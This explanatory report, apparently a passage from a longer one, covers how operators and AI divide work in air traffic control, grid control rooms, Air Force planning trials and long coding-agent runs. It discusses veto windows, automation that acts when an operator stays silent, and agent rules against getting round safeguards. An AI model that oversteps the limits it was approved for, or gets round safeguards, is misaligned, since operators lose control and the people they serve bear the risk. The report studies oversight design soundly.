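The missing estimate blocks Proactive-Strong even though traffic alone scores above that mode's threshold. This is a sensible precaution, because in Proactive-Strong CODA treats silence as consent, and a silent controller may be too tired or overloaded to notice the announcement. In Proactive-Light, a controller who misses the message keeps the task.

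The two safeguards against switching work in different cases. Suppose traffic is at 3 and the forecast flickers between 3 and 2, so the score moves between 3.0 and 2.4. A single threshold at 2.5 would change the mode each time, but with separate thresholds CODA stays in Proactive-Strong because 2.4 is above 2.2. If traffic is at 2 instead, the same flicker moves the score between 2.6 and 2.0, and only the 60-second dwell time prevents a change because the separate thresholds no longer help.

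In the example, CODA reached Proactive-Strong even though task load was low and the controller was fine, because the formula takes only the highest score. Yet Veyrié and colleagues describe that mode as a response to high traffic and high task load in a controller under strain. The formula requires a reliable estimate of the controller's state, but the estimate doesn't have to show that the controller needs help.

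The same formula could make boredom worse. If a controller became drowsy in a quiet sector, a high state score alone could move CODA to a higher level of automation and leave the controller with even less to do. MINIMA Consortium's *Evaluation Results* (2018) describes an earlier European project that used brain activity, among other signals, to detect flagging attention during highly automated work. That project treated low vigilance as a harmful effect of automation, which suggests that designers should use separate indices for fatigue and overload.

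If a sensor fails during a peak and CODA loses the estimate, it drops out of Proactive-Strong without waiting for the dwell time, and the controller must suddenly approve each transfer. A safer rule would let CODA finish the tasks it already has but require approval for new ones. One published rule returns CODA to Manual when the estimate disappears, but the paper's example allows Proactive-Light without an estimate. Unless the designer resolves this conflict, heavy traffic could keep raising the mode and the missing estimate could keep lowering it.

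### Making the rules explainable

The three indices each have a current and a predicted level, which makes six inputs. Each input has three possible values, so there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. No controller could learn them all, and a safety analyst would struggle to review them. Veyrié and colleagues therefore reduced them to a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommendation to increase automation, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

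They limited the tree to a depth of four questions, so it has at most 16 endings. Each ending has its own explanation, such as "increase automation because traffic is high or will soon be high". The limit also means that each recommendation leaves out at least two of the six inputs. A reviewer should check that the tree uses the controller's state when it matters.

The researchers also used questionnaires to collect 215 judgements about what CODA should do in particular situations. Respondents included project partners, students and expert controllers. These judgements can show where designers and users disagree, but many came from people who do not control traffic, so Veyrié and colleagues used them only as a preliminary aid to tuning the policy.

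### What controllers asked for

Between November 2023 and October 2024, the team held three workshops in Toulouse. Eight expert controllers took part, four in the first workshop and two in each of the others. All were instructors with more than 15 years' experience. Three student controllers joined the first workshop, and two engineering students joined the second.

In the third workshop, the controllers rejected a five-second veto window as "much too short" and said "10 is better, 15 even better". They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA started it. The illustrative twelve seconds for a veto in the earlier time budget falls within their preferred range. Being able to take a task back until it starts may be more useful than a longer countdown, because the controller can finish talking to a pilot first.

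The controllers wanted a colour-coded time bar to show mode changes about five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects how they plan their traffic. They were uncomfortable with three minutes' notice. These timings come from only two people, who were discussing a prototype, not using it to manage live traffic. They are good starting values for a test, but designers should not adopt them as standards.

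A five-minute preview also depends on forecasts that may be wrong. CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out* reports that the project's first model for predicting controllers' tasks had accuracy problems because data was limited, so the researchers developed a second. In the worked example, if CODA predicted a traffic level of 3 when 2 was correct, it would calculate a score of 2.6 instead of 2.0. The time bar would then show Proactive-Strong when Proactive-Light was enough. Controllers who saw many wrong previews would probably stop planning around them.

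The controllers also complained that "you cannot see what CODA is doing", but they did not want constant explanations. They preferred a short reason when a task changed hands, with details available on request. They wanted a simple fatigue warning instead of a continuous reading of their mental state, and suggested that CODA also alert the supervisor. They asked for CODA's changes to appear on the radar screen with a symbol showing where they came from, because a separate display would be one more thing to monitor.

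The first version of the design had three columns: one for unassigned tasks, one for the controller's and one for CODA's. Controllers questioned the need for a separate unassigned column and suggested placing those tasks between the other two columns. Their feedback led to a final version with only the controller's column and CODA's.

### The simulation of March 2025

CODA's main test took place in Madrid in March 2025, with four controllers. They worked at realistic workstations and spoke to people playing the pilots. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another, and had two sharp peaks in a third. The prototype had two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, the controller approved each proposal. At the higher level, CODA automatically assigned flights to an AI, and the controller could take them back.

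Bonelli, who led the project, reports these results:

- There were measurably fewer conflicts at peak traffic.
- Vigilance and situation awareness improved, and stress and fatigue fell.
- Mental workload did not change significantly.
- Efficiency improved slightly, but there was no measurable gain in throughput or cost efficiency.

Bonelli attributes the workload result to the time controllers needed to learn the system and to the need to monitor the AI's flights. Practice would not remove the need for monitoring. If an AI saves a controller 60 seconds of work on a flight but requires 50 seconds of watching, the controller gains only 10 seconds. With four participants, the test could easily have missed a real change in workload in either direction. The project team still expects CODA to increase capacity, but the simulation did not show this.

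The prototype also differed from the design that Veyrié and colleagues published in 2026. For technical reasons, the prototype allocated whole flights, whereas the later design allocates individual support tasks and keeps CODA away from conflicts. The reduction in conflicts is therefore not evidence for the later design. It may be due as much to the AI that handled the flights as to CODA's choice of when to hand them over.

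In the simulation, the researchers reliably assessed the controllers' current state with electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through sensors on the scalp. They predicted workload and fatigue reasonably well, but their predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. A designer could therefore put more weight on the current level for the controller-state index than for traffic, which is easier to forecast from flight plans.

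The project's website is more positive about workload. It announces that deliverable D6.3, CODA's final validation report, shows "improvements in workload, stress, and fatigue". CODA's *Technical results accomplished* (2025) describes the report's submission that November as the end of the technical work. The improvement may have appeared in earlier work, since D6.3 covers a concept workshop and a smaller simulation as well as the Madrid test, or it may have been too small to be significant. The announcement gives no figures. Bonelli's account is safer to rely on because it is more specific and less flattering to the project, so CODA's effect on workload remains unproven.

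### Who should start the change?

Automation is *adaptive* if the system changes the division of work and *adaptable* if the operator does. CODA is a mixture because it starts most changes, but the controller can refuse or reverse them, or select Manual. The automated colleague in the Maastricht trial was adaptable, since controllers decided which flights to delegate to it.

The case for adaptive automation is that operators are least able to reorganise their work when they most need to. An air traffic controller with fifteen aircraft and several pilots calling may not have the attention to choose tasks for an assistant, explain them and check that it has understood. A system that predicts a peak in workload can offer help while the controller still has time to consider it. It can also detect when a tired controller needs help but hasn't asked for it.

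However, the system has incomplete information about what the controller intends. Veyrié and colleagues give the example of a controller who deliberately delays an instruction to keep several options open. CODA could mistake the delayed instruction for an overdue task. If CODA takes over the task, the controller has to notice, reclaim it and restore the plan during a busy period. Surprises like this could take more attention than the assistance saves, and frequent changes of mode make it harder to remember which rules apply.

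Adaptable automation avoids most surprises because the controller makes the change. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, explored a version of it with a small group of Swedish air traffic control experts, two of whom tried the assistant in a simulator. The experts disliked the idea of delegating a conflict to the assistant, because other aircraft could change course at any moment and they could not tell how the assistant would react. They also feared losing their skills if it solved most conflicts and handed back only the hardest ones.

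The group then designed a task they would delegate to the assistant. A flight from Norway to Poland could save distance by flying directly to its destination, but only after passing a restricted area, which could take 30 minutes. The controller would ask the assistant to watch the flight and report when the direct route was clear of that area, and would then need about ten seconds to check for conflicts. This would replace half an hour of repeated checks with two short interactions, and the controller would know what the assistant was doing because they had requested it.

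Such delegation depends on the controller thinking of it in time. Controllers can also delegate too much in quiet periods. One controller in the Maastricht trial left nearly the whole airspace to the automation for about an hour. Neither delegation nor adaptive automation protects controllers' skills by itself. Adaptive automation returns work to controllers when traffic is light, so they practise in easy periods and get help when traffic is heavy. The controllers in CODA's workshops recommended moderate use for this reason. An employer could also schedule regular simulator sessions in which controllers handle a traffic peak without the assistant.

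For work that changes over minutes, a mixture of controller-approved and automatic transfers, within narrow limits, seems best. Before a shift, the controller selects the tasks the assistant may take and the highest mode it may use. During the shift, the assistant monitors the load and proposes transfers, and the controller decides. The assistant takes tasks without approval only if they are easy to reverse and approving them would take about as long as doing them, as with a routine reminder to a neighbouring sector. The controller can lock any flight that is part of a plan the assistant has no information about.

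This recommendation is based mostly on reasoning, because none of these studies compared adaptive and adaptable automation on the same traffic. Veyrié and colleagues propose testing CODA against an assistant whose mode stays fixed. A third group, in which controllers choose the mode themselves, would show whether the system times mode changes better than they do. The test should include a sudden peak, a failed sensor and a wrong forecast, because the arrangements are most likely to differ in those cases.

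## Planning hours to months ahead

An operator with hours to plan can examine options more thoroughly than during a ten-minute overload. Before approving tomorrow's shutdown of a power line, a grid engineer can ask an AI for several plans, and the AI can calculate for an hour before it answers. The engineer can then compare the plans, find out what would happen if the wind dropped, have a colleague look for faults in the preferred plan, and revise it.

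The drawback is that planners know less about the situation they are planning for. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to operators think aloud at TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. As the moment of action approaches, uncertainty falls but time pressure rises. They therefore propose a different division of work for each timeframe:

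| Timeframe | Operator | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Narrows the problem and carries out the plan | Searches quickly within those limits | One plan |
| Same day | Sets priorities, develops plans and judges them | Searches again each time the operator adds a condition | A set of plans to use in turn as conditions change |
| Day ahead | Looks for patterns in the expected congestion | Works through several forecasts | Groups of plans for different forecasts |

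A day ahead, the operator might ask the AI to test a plan made for one forecast against another. Suppose two forecasts disagree about tomorrow's wind. These illustrative figures show the highest loading on any line, as a share of its limit:

| Plan | Strong wind | Weak wind |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 118% |
| B | 115% | 84% |
| C | 96% | 97% |

Plan C is second best under both forecasts, but it is the only plan that does not overload a line under either. An AI that picked the plan with the lowest loading under the more likely forecast would not propose Plan C.

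The operator could also wait for a better forecast, if the remedy can be carried out quickly enough. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, point out that switching a line is quick but starting a power plant can take hours. If a plant needs three hours to start and the evening peak begins at 18:00, the operator has to decide by 15:00, even if the 16:00 forecast would show whether the plant is needed.

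Feedback on plans comes late or not at all. Grid planners follow the *N-1 rule*, under which the grid must keep working after the loss of any one component. On most days nothing fails, so a plan that would have led to a blackout after a fault looks as good at the end of the day as a safe one. Flaws in a winter maintenance schedule may take months to appear, and its author may have changed jobs by then. Marot and colleagues warn of *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of how the person made it. A control room can counter this bias by replaying recorded days and testing each plan against faults that did not happen.

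### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

TenneT's GridOptions is one of the first AI-based tools to help operators choose remedies in a high-voltage control room. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a first version that covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, where new solar parks have changed how power flows.

The tool looks for ways to rearrange the connections inside substations. Power lines meet there at metal bars called busbars, and opening the *coupler*, the switch between two busbars, pushes power onto different paths. This is much cheaper than *redispatch*, in which the grid company pays power plants to change their output. Germany spent €2.9 billion on managing congestion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). The paper presents a similar tool that planners at two European grid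 companies are testing.

GridOptions builds its plans in five steps:

1. It takes the forecasts for the next day and estimates the load on every line, for each permitted arrangement and each time step. It does this with all equipment working and again with each component out of service.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay within safe limits, and prefers those that remain usable for many hours.
3. It links arrangements into plans for the whole day and searches for the best plans under many different priorities.
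4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in total.
5. It recalculates those plans with the more exact simulator that operators already use, and displays the results in a table.

The third step balances five objectives: low loading in normal operation, low loading after a failure, few switching times, few open couplers, and little change from one arrangement to the next. The tool repeatedly assigns random weights to these objectives and finds the plan with the lowest weighted total.

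Suppose plan A has a peak loading of 90% and requires four switching operations, while plan B has a peak of 98% and requires one. If each operation counts as much as one percentage point of loading, A scores 94 and B scores 99, so A is better because lower scores are preferred. If each counts as much as five points, A scores 110 and B scores 103, so B is better. The operator's table can include both plans because nobody has to decide in advance how much a switching operation matters.

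The first deployment gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans rather than a new set every day, because calculating a new set took too long and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. Each evening the tool checked the shortlisted plans against the new forecast, while a separate search for better plans ran on past days. Developers could update the list about once a month, after going through the new plans with operators. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) also recommends choosing a small set beforehand, because no operator can judge thousands of arrangements in real time.

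A shortlist may leave out the ideal plan for an unusual day. That seems acceptable, because an operator who does not understand a plan cannot tell when to abandon it.

Operators keep full control because they may know things that weren't included in the calculation, and because they are responsible for the result. Viebahn and colleagues also had to win over people whose existing tools identified problems but didn't suggest solutions. GridOptions offers a range of plans, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, so that the choice visibly stays with the operator, which is why its developers class it as evaluative AI.

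### Evidence from its use

According to its developers, fairly simple plans from GridOptions often cut the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. These reductions are calculated, and they do not measure how often operators adopted the plans.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, had all eight users of GridOptions, who were senior operators, each work through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, although two people needed help fairly often. Trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three of the eight then used the tool freely and rated it 92 out of 100 for usability and zero for workload. These ratings may be too favourable, because the researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first round. The study shows that operators can navigate GridOptions, but it did not test whether they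 would notice bad advice, because no task included a poor plan.

For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight TenneT operators during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next. Operators compared the tool's suggestions with their own judgement. They also put much effort into checking forecasts against live measurements, because new forecasts arrived only every one to three hours.

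In one case, part of the grid reached 110% of its limit although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The operator began preparing a backup plan. At 120%, the alarms confirmed the problem, and the operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither was good enough. GridOptions depends on the same kind of forecast, so it could not have warned of this overload the evening before.

A planning tool can miss a lot even when the forecast is right, as shown in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026). Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues searched every permitted plan for one heavily congested day on TenneT's grid, within set limits on switching. They found about 164 million plans that nobody could improve on one objective without worsening another, with only 83 different combinations of scores among them.

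They also ran an evolutionary search, a common shortcut that repeatedly mixes and alters earlier plans. After 30 minutes it had found no plan that met the N-1 rule, although such plans existed and some needed only one switching operation all day. An operator who saw only these results might have paid for redispatch needlessly. The full search took under three minutes once the line loads were known, but calculating those loads takes substantial computing. The study also treated the forecast as exact.

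Scores also leave out some of what operators care about. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid arrangements to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. They then turned the objections into rules for the software. Grid companies could do the same whenever operators reject a plan, using their reasons to improve the next set of proposals.

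### Air traffic up to a week ahead

Air traffic flow planners match the number of expected flights to the number controllers can handle, starting up to seven days ahead. Suppose a sector can take 40 flights an hour and planners expect 46 in one hour next Friday afternoon. They could move six flights to other times or routes, or split the sector between two teams of controllers. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe research on using idle neighbouring sectors, adjusting flight paths to reduce predicted conflicts, and redrawing sector boundaries to even out controllers' workload.

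*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) argues that machine learning suits this pre-tactical work better than tactical control. Machine learning can help planners balance many goals under considerable uncertainty. Tactical controllers resolve particular conflicts with less uncertainty and need a partner that behaves consistently. Conventional conflict-resolution software follows fixed rules, so it is more predictable than a probabilistic system. Planners also have time to read an explanation, while a busy controller may want any workable solution.

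Cocchioni and colleagues drew their guidelines from two projects. In one, 36 controllers responded better to advice that matched the distance they liked to keep between aircraft, while more detailed explanations had no consistent effect. In the other, with 21 participants, experts thought explanations would be more useful for planning than for urgent work. But participants in both experiments were asked to resolve conflicts between aircraft, so neither experiment tested whether machine learning improves planning.

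The argument is still persuasive about the value of review time, but it is weaker on uncertainty, because a model trained on past traffic may do badly when a strike or a volcanic ash cloud creates conditions absent from its training data. A planner should know which past days a recommendation is based on and keep some spare capacity for the day of operation.

### Military planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI planning in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The plans concerned events minutes or hours away, but the trials are among the few that compare people's plans with software's. The second and third took place in Las Vegas in 2025:

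| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon system to destroy an identified target | Plan a series of actions, such as an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base |
| Comparison | Crews without AI and crews with it | Plans by US, Canadian and British personnel and plans by software |
| Time to produce plans | 16 minutes for people, about 8 seconds for software | About 19 minutes for people, under a minute for software |
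| Quality | Software about as accurate as people | 48% of people's plans viable, 97% for the best software |

Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds, far more than anyone could examine. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who took part, gives a lower count of ten plans from the software and three from the crew. He adds that some of the software's plans would not have worked. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

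DASH 3 is the coalition trial. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the 48% and 97% figures, and the Royal Australian Air Force describes what appears to be the same trial as cutting battle planning from minutes to seconds. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained several reasons for caution to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

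- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under stress. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people partly forgot. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software.
- The 97% belongs to the best of several tools, and none was ready for operational use.
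- Producing possible plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The Air Force judged the plans itself, and its published accounts don't include the scoring rules or any indication that the judges were blind to which plans came from software. The trial is good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people facing an unfamiliar problem. It is weaker evidence about quality, because experienced planners working on familiar problems would probably have scored above 48%.

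Plans with a 97% success rate still need review. If mistakes occur independently, a list of ten plans has about a one in four chance of containing at least one that would fail. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point.

*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a later Air Force battle-management trial. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior official's prediction that AI will transform wargames, in which officers explore how a conflict might unfold. Wargames leave much more time than DASH did to ask why a plan fails.

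### More judgement or a faster tempo?

Suppose a crew has 20 minutes to respond to a threat. If people take 19 minutes to write a plan, the crew has one minute to judge it. Software that writes a plan in one minute leaves the crew 19 minutes, which is enough to examine several plans and reject them all. But if their superiors cut the deadline to five minutes, or give the crew four threats to deal with in the same 20 minutes, the crew has only four minutes to judge each response.

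Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force, a participant in the trials, wanted AI to free up time for the human aspects of warfare. After DASH 2, Ohlund, another participant, welcomed the prospect of carrying out several attacks at once. The published results include how quickly plans were produced, but not how long anyone spent examining them.

In combat, faster planning will probably raise the tempo, because commanders whose opponents also plan faster have a reason to use the saved minutes to act sooner. Commanders who want more judgement have to reserve time for it. For example, they could require ten minutes' review of any strike that is not urgent self-defence, and limit the software to three plans. Grid operators can more easily use the saved time for judgement, because the evening peak arrives at the same hour however fast their software runs.

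### Plays and work agreements

Planners can also save time for whoever is on duty later by agreeing on a response in advance. In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman compared this to a sports team's playbook. Everyone has learned the plays, so a captain can start one with a short call and change details if necessary. In a 2005 study by Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues, people supervised up to eight robots in simulated games of capture the flag. They did best when they could combine plays with manual control, although this slightly increased their workload.

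A *work agreement* adds to the play by specifying what each partner must, may and may not do, and under what conditions. These permissions need deliberate planning. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the US Air Force will need new permissions, doctrine and training before its people are comfortable with AI agents.

Some grid companies already prepare responses to faults or let software act within limits. Lindner (2026) studies *curative* operation, in which a company acts after a fault instead of paying to prevent every possible overload beforehand. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss grid, lets an AI tool choose and activate the reserve power that balances supply and demand, while operators regularly check the results (Swissgrid, 2026).

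The storm example shows what a play with its work agreement could look like. One line has fallen, and the neighbouring line can carry the extra load for about ten minutes. The evening before, the dispatcher approved three switching plans based on the storm forecast. All the figures are illustrative.

| Part | What the dispatcher and the AI have agreed |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A line fails, its neighbour exceeds 100% of its limit, and two separate measurements confirm it. |
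| AI action | Within 30 seconds, the AI rechecks the three plans against live data and shows the best one with its main drawback. It then waits for approval. After six minutes without a decision, it sounds an alarm and announces that it will switch at eight minutes. |
| Limit | The AI may use only the approved plans, and only remote switches at substations where nobody is working. Without the dispatcher's approval, it may not cut off customers or leave a town on a single connection. If no plan passes, it calls a second dispatcher and leaves the switches alone. |
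| Operator's right to stop it | One button stops the play at any moment before switching, and only the dispatcher can restart it. Afterwards, the dispatcher can order the switches back. |
| End condition | The play ends when the line has stayed below 90% for 15 minutes and the dispatcher confirms it. It ends at once if a second fault occurs or a measurement fails. The approval expires at midnight. |

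The play lets operators check a familiar remedy instead of urgently searching for one. The limit on occupied substations matters because switching can endanger maintenance staff nearby, and operators coordinate with them first, as Koster notes. The play ends if a second fault occurs because nobody checked the plans against two faults.

Switching without the dispatcher's answer is the most debatable part, because a silent dispatcher may be overloaded rather than consenting. The agreement allows it only because the line will otherwise fail, a person approved the plan when there was time to think, and two minutes' notice is far longer than a veto window measured in seconds. A company that finds this unacceptable can have the system raise the alarm without switching, but it then needs a second dispatcher who can always answer.

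### How plans go wrong

Planners may fix on the first plan they see. GridOptions first shows the default arrangement, with every coupler closed, which operators prefer whenever it is feasible. Starting there is sensible, but it can make every alternative look like an unwelcome change. Approving a plan without opening a second is one sign of this problem. A supervisor can check for it by replaying past days with the plans listed in a different order. It helps if planners write down what a good plan must achieve before they look at any.

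**Options can differ only on the surface.** Three plans may use different substations but rely on the same wind forecast, so one forecast error would make all three fail. Plans can also score the same but differ in substance, as in Groeneveld and colleagues' results, where millions of plans shared the same scores. Two plans with equal scores are still useful alternatives if one of them works when a particular coupler jams. Planners can test a set by removing one assumption at a time and counting how many plans still work. If repeatedly none do, the set offers less choice than it appears to.

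**The reasons for a plan can be lost at a shift change.** TenneT's operators treated each problem as an open case and kept track of it largely in their heads, sometimes with a notepad. An incoming operator may close an open coupler without knowing that it is open to protect against a fault expected at 17:00. Repeated calculations after a handover and calls to colleagues who have gone home are early signs that such knowledge is being lost. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, suggest that AI could preserve it when military staff rotate, but this is a research proposal.

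A simpler remedy is to attach a short note to every plan, giving its purpose, the forecast it relies on, the rejected alternatives and the condition for abandoning it. The AI can draft the note, but the outgoing operator should correct it, because the choice may have depended on something the AI has no record of, such as a phone call. Before taking over, the incoming operator explains what would make them abandon the plan.

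## Delegating long tasks to AI agents

People who delegate software work to an AI agent often see the work only after it is done, whereas grid operators review a switching plan before anyone carries it out. The agent can spend hours writing code, running it and correcting its own mistakes. As these runs get longer, the person delegating moves from approving each step to interrupting when needed, and then to reviewing results.

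Suppose an online shop stores each customer's address as one line of text, but its new courier needs the street, town and postcode separately. A developer asks an agent to split 200,000 addresses, adapt the checkout page, and delete the old address lines once the separate fields work. The developer is the operator, because they are responsible for parcels that go to the wrong house. The run lengths below are illustrative.

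| Developer's role | Run length | What the developer does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Seconds | Reads every command before the agent runs it | Approves out of habit |
| Interrupting when needed | Minutes | Follows the agent's activity and stops it if it goes wrong | Looks away at the wrong moment |
| Reviewing results | Hours | Checks the finished code, the tests and the agent's report | Misses a mistake in a large amount of work |

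If an agent runs 300 commands and a developer spends ten seconds approving each one, approval takes 50 minutes. Approving commands one by one also draws attention to individual commands when the mistake may be in the agent's plan. For example, an agent processing addresses that assumes the town is the last word before the postcode will turn "King's Lynn" into "Lynn", even though every command it runs looks harmless. A developer who watches the addresses as they are processed is more likely to notice the error.

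A developer who reviews only the result may find the mistake after the agent has built the checkout page around it. Mathematicians face a similar problem. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a collection of AI-generated proofs in October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

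The developer can combine these roles in one task. They might let the agent work alone on a copy of the addresses but require it to get their approval before it deletes the originals. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the developer would be an observer for most of the work and an approver for the deletion.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how users of the coding agent Claude Code make this change. Anthropic measured *turns*, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

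| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical (median) turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which Claude acts without asking for approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |

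The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that its models could already work alone for longer than users let them. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users arrived and others returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Experienced users use automatic approval more often, and they also interrupt the agent more. A user who reviews each command before it runs can stop the agent by refusing one, so they rarely need to interrupt. With automatic approval on, interrupting is the main way to correct the agent while it works. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users watch actively and have a better sense of when to step in.

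The numbers don't require that second explanation. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they do not, whatever their experience, and that all sessions have the same number of turns:

20% of sessions without approval: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

40% of sessions without approval: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

These invented rates reproduce both of Anthropic's figures without anyone becoming more vigilant. The real users may well have become more skilled, but the rise in interruptions does not show that they did. The most experienced users are also unusual, because the comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day.

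The reasons for stopping are more useful to someone delegating a task. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The developer could prevent some of these stops by stating at the start how to treat addresses abroad.

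Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells the agent, and its data do not measure how many mistakes users caught under either arrangement. Still, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would slow work very little. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. If that rate applied to the address change, the developer would have to approve two or three of the 300 commands.

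These rates come from late 2025 and early 2026, and people have since delegated more. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and put average use at 20 hours a week. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The newer data doesn't show whether approvals and interruptions still rise together, so a company should measure both among its own staff.

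### Choosing what to delegate

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
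| Monitoring the training of a model for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | 25%, August to mid-October |

The hours refer to how long a person would need, and an agent may finish a three-hour task in twenty minutes. The evaluation group METR uses a similar measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The developer therefore cannot infer from a long horizon how long to leave an agent alone. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

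A success rate below 50% can still make delegation worthwhile. Suppose a failed attempt is useless and the developer then has to do the whole task. Delegation saves time on average if:

success rate × time the person would need > time to brief the agent and check its work

Delegating a task saves time only if briefing the agent and checking its work take less time than the task's length multiplied by the agent's success rate. That limit is 83 minutes for a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, and 126 minutes for a six-hour task with a 35% success rate. The longer task leaves more time for briefing and checking even though the agent fails more often.

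The rule assumes that the developer recognises every failure. If they miss one in ten, then out of 100 tasks with a 46% success rate they would accept 46 good results and about five bad ones, so roughly one accepted result in ten would be wrong. The ease of detecting failures therefore matters as much as the failure rate. The developer can test address-splitting code on 500 addresses they have already split by hand. Monitoring has a 79% success rate but is harder to check, because the agent sends no alert whether it has missed a fault or there was none to report.

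The figures also differ far more between the two task types than between the two lengths, so it may be worth keeping separate records for each kind of work. Some of that difference may come from the tasks within each type, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. Researchers also chose which tasks to give to agents, so the figures may be too high for tasks chosen at random.

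Agents that cannot finish a task alone may succeed with a little help. In a September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. A developer who delegates a task of that length can expect to answer questions while the agent works.

### Asking, continuing and reporting obstacles

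AI developers also try to teach their models when to ask for human input. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. OpenAI added rules for agents to its counterpart, the Model Spec, in 2025.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Look for ways to ask without halting the work, and pause above all before a destructive action | Weigh the burden of a question against the cost of a wrong assumption, and pause where the agreed scope requires it |
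| Continuing | Keep working productively while waiting, but report failure instead of getting round a safeguard | Continue only within the agreed scope, which has to include a time or condition for stopping |
| Reversibility | Make choices clear and easy to reverse | Limit side effects, prefer reversible steps and tell the user about effects they may not expect |

Both documents accept that constant questions make an agent useless for long work. Their main difference is that the constitution relies more on the model's judgement of when a pause is worth the delay, while the Model Spec relies more on limits that the user and the model have agreed. A sensible brief for the address change uses both. The model's judgement suits unforeseen problems, such as an address with no postcode, and agreed limits are better for anything the developer can state beforehand, such as how many hours the agent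 may run.

The Rundown AI describes an agent that paused at the right moment. Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a faulty data-processing system at Anthropic, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. The engineer could still refuse, and had test results to help make the decision.

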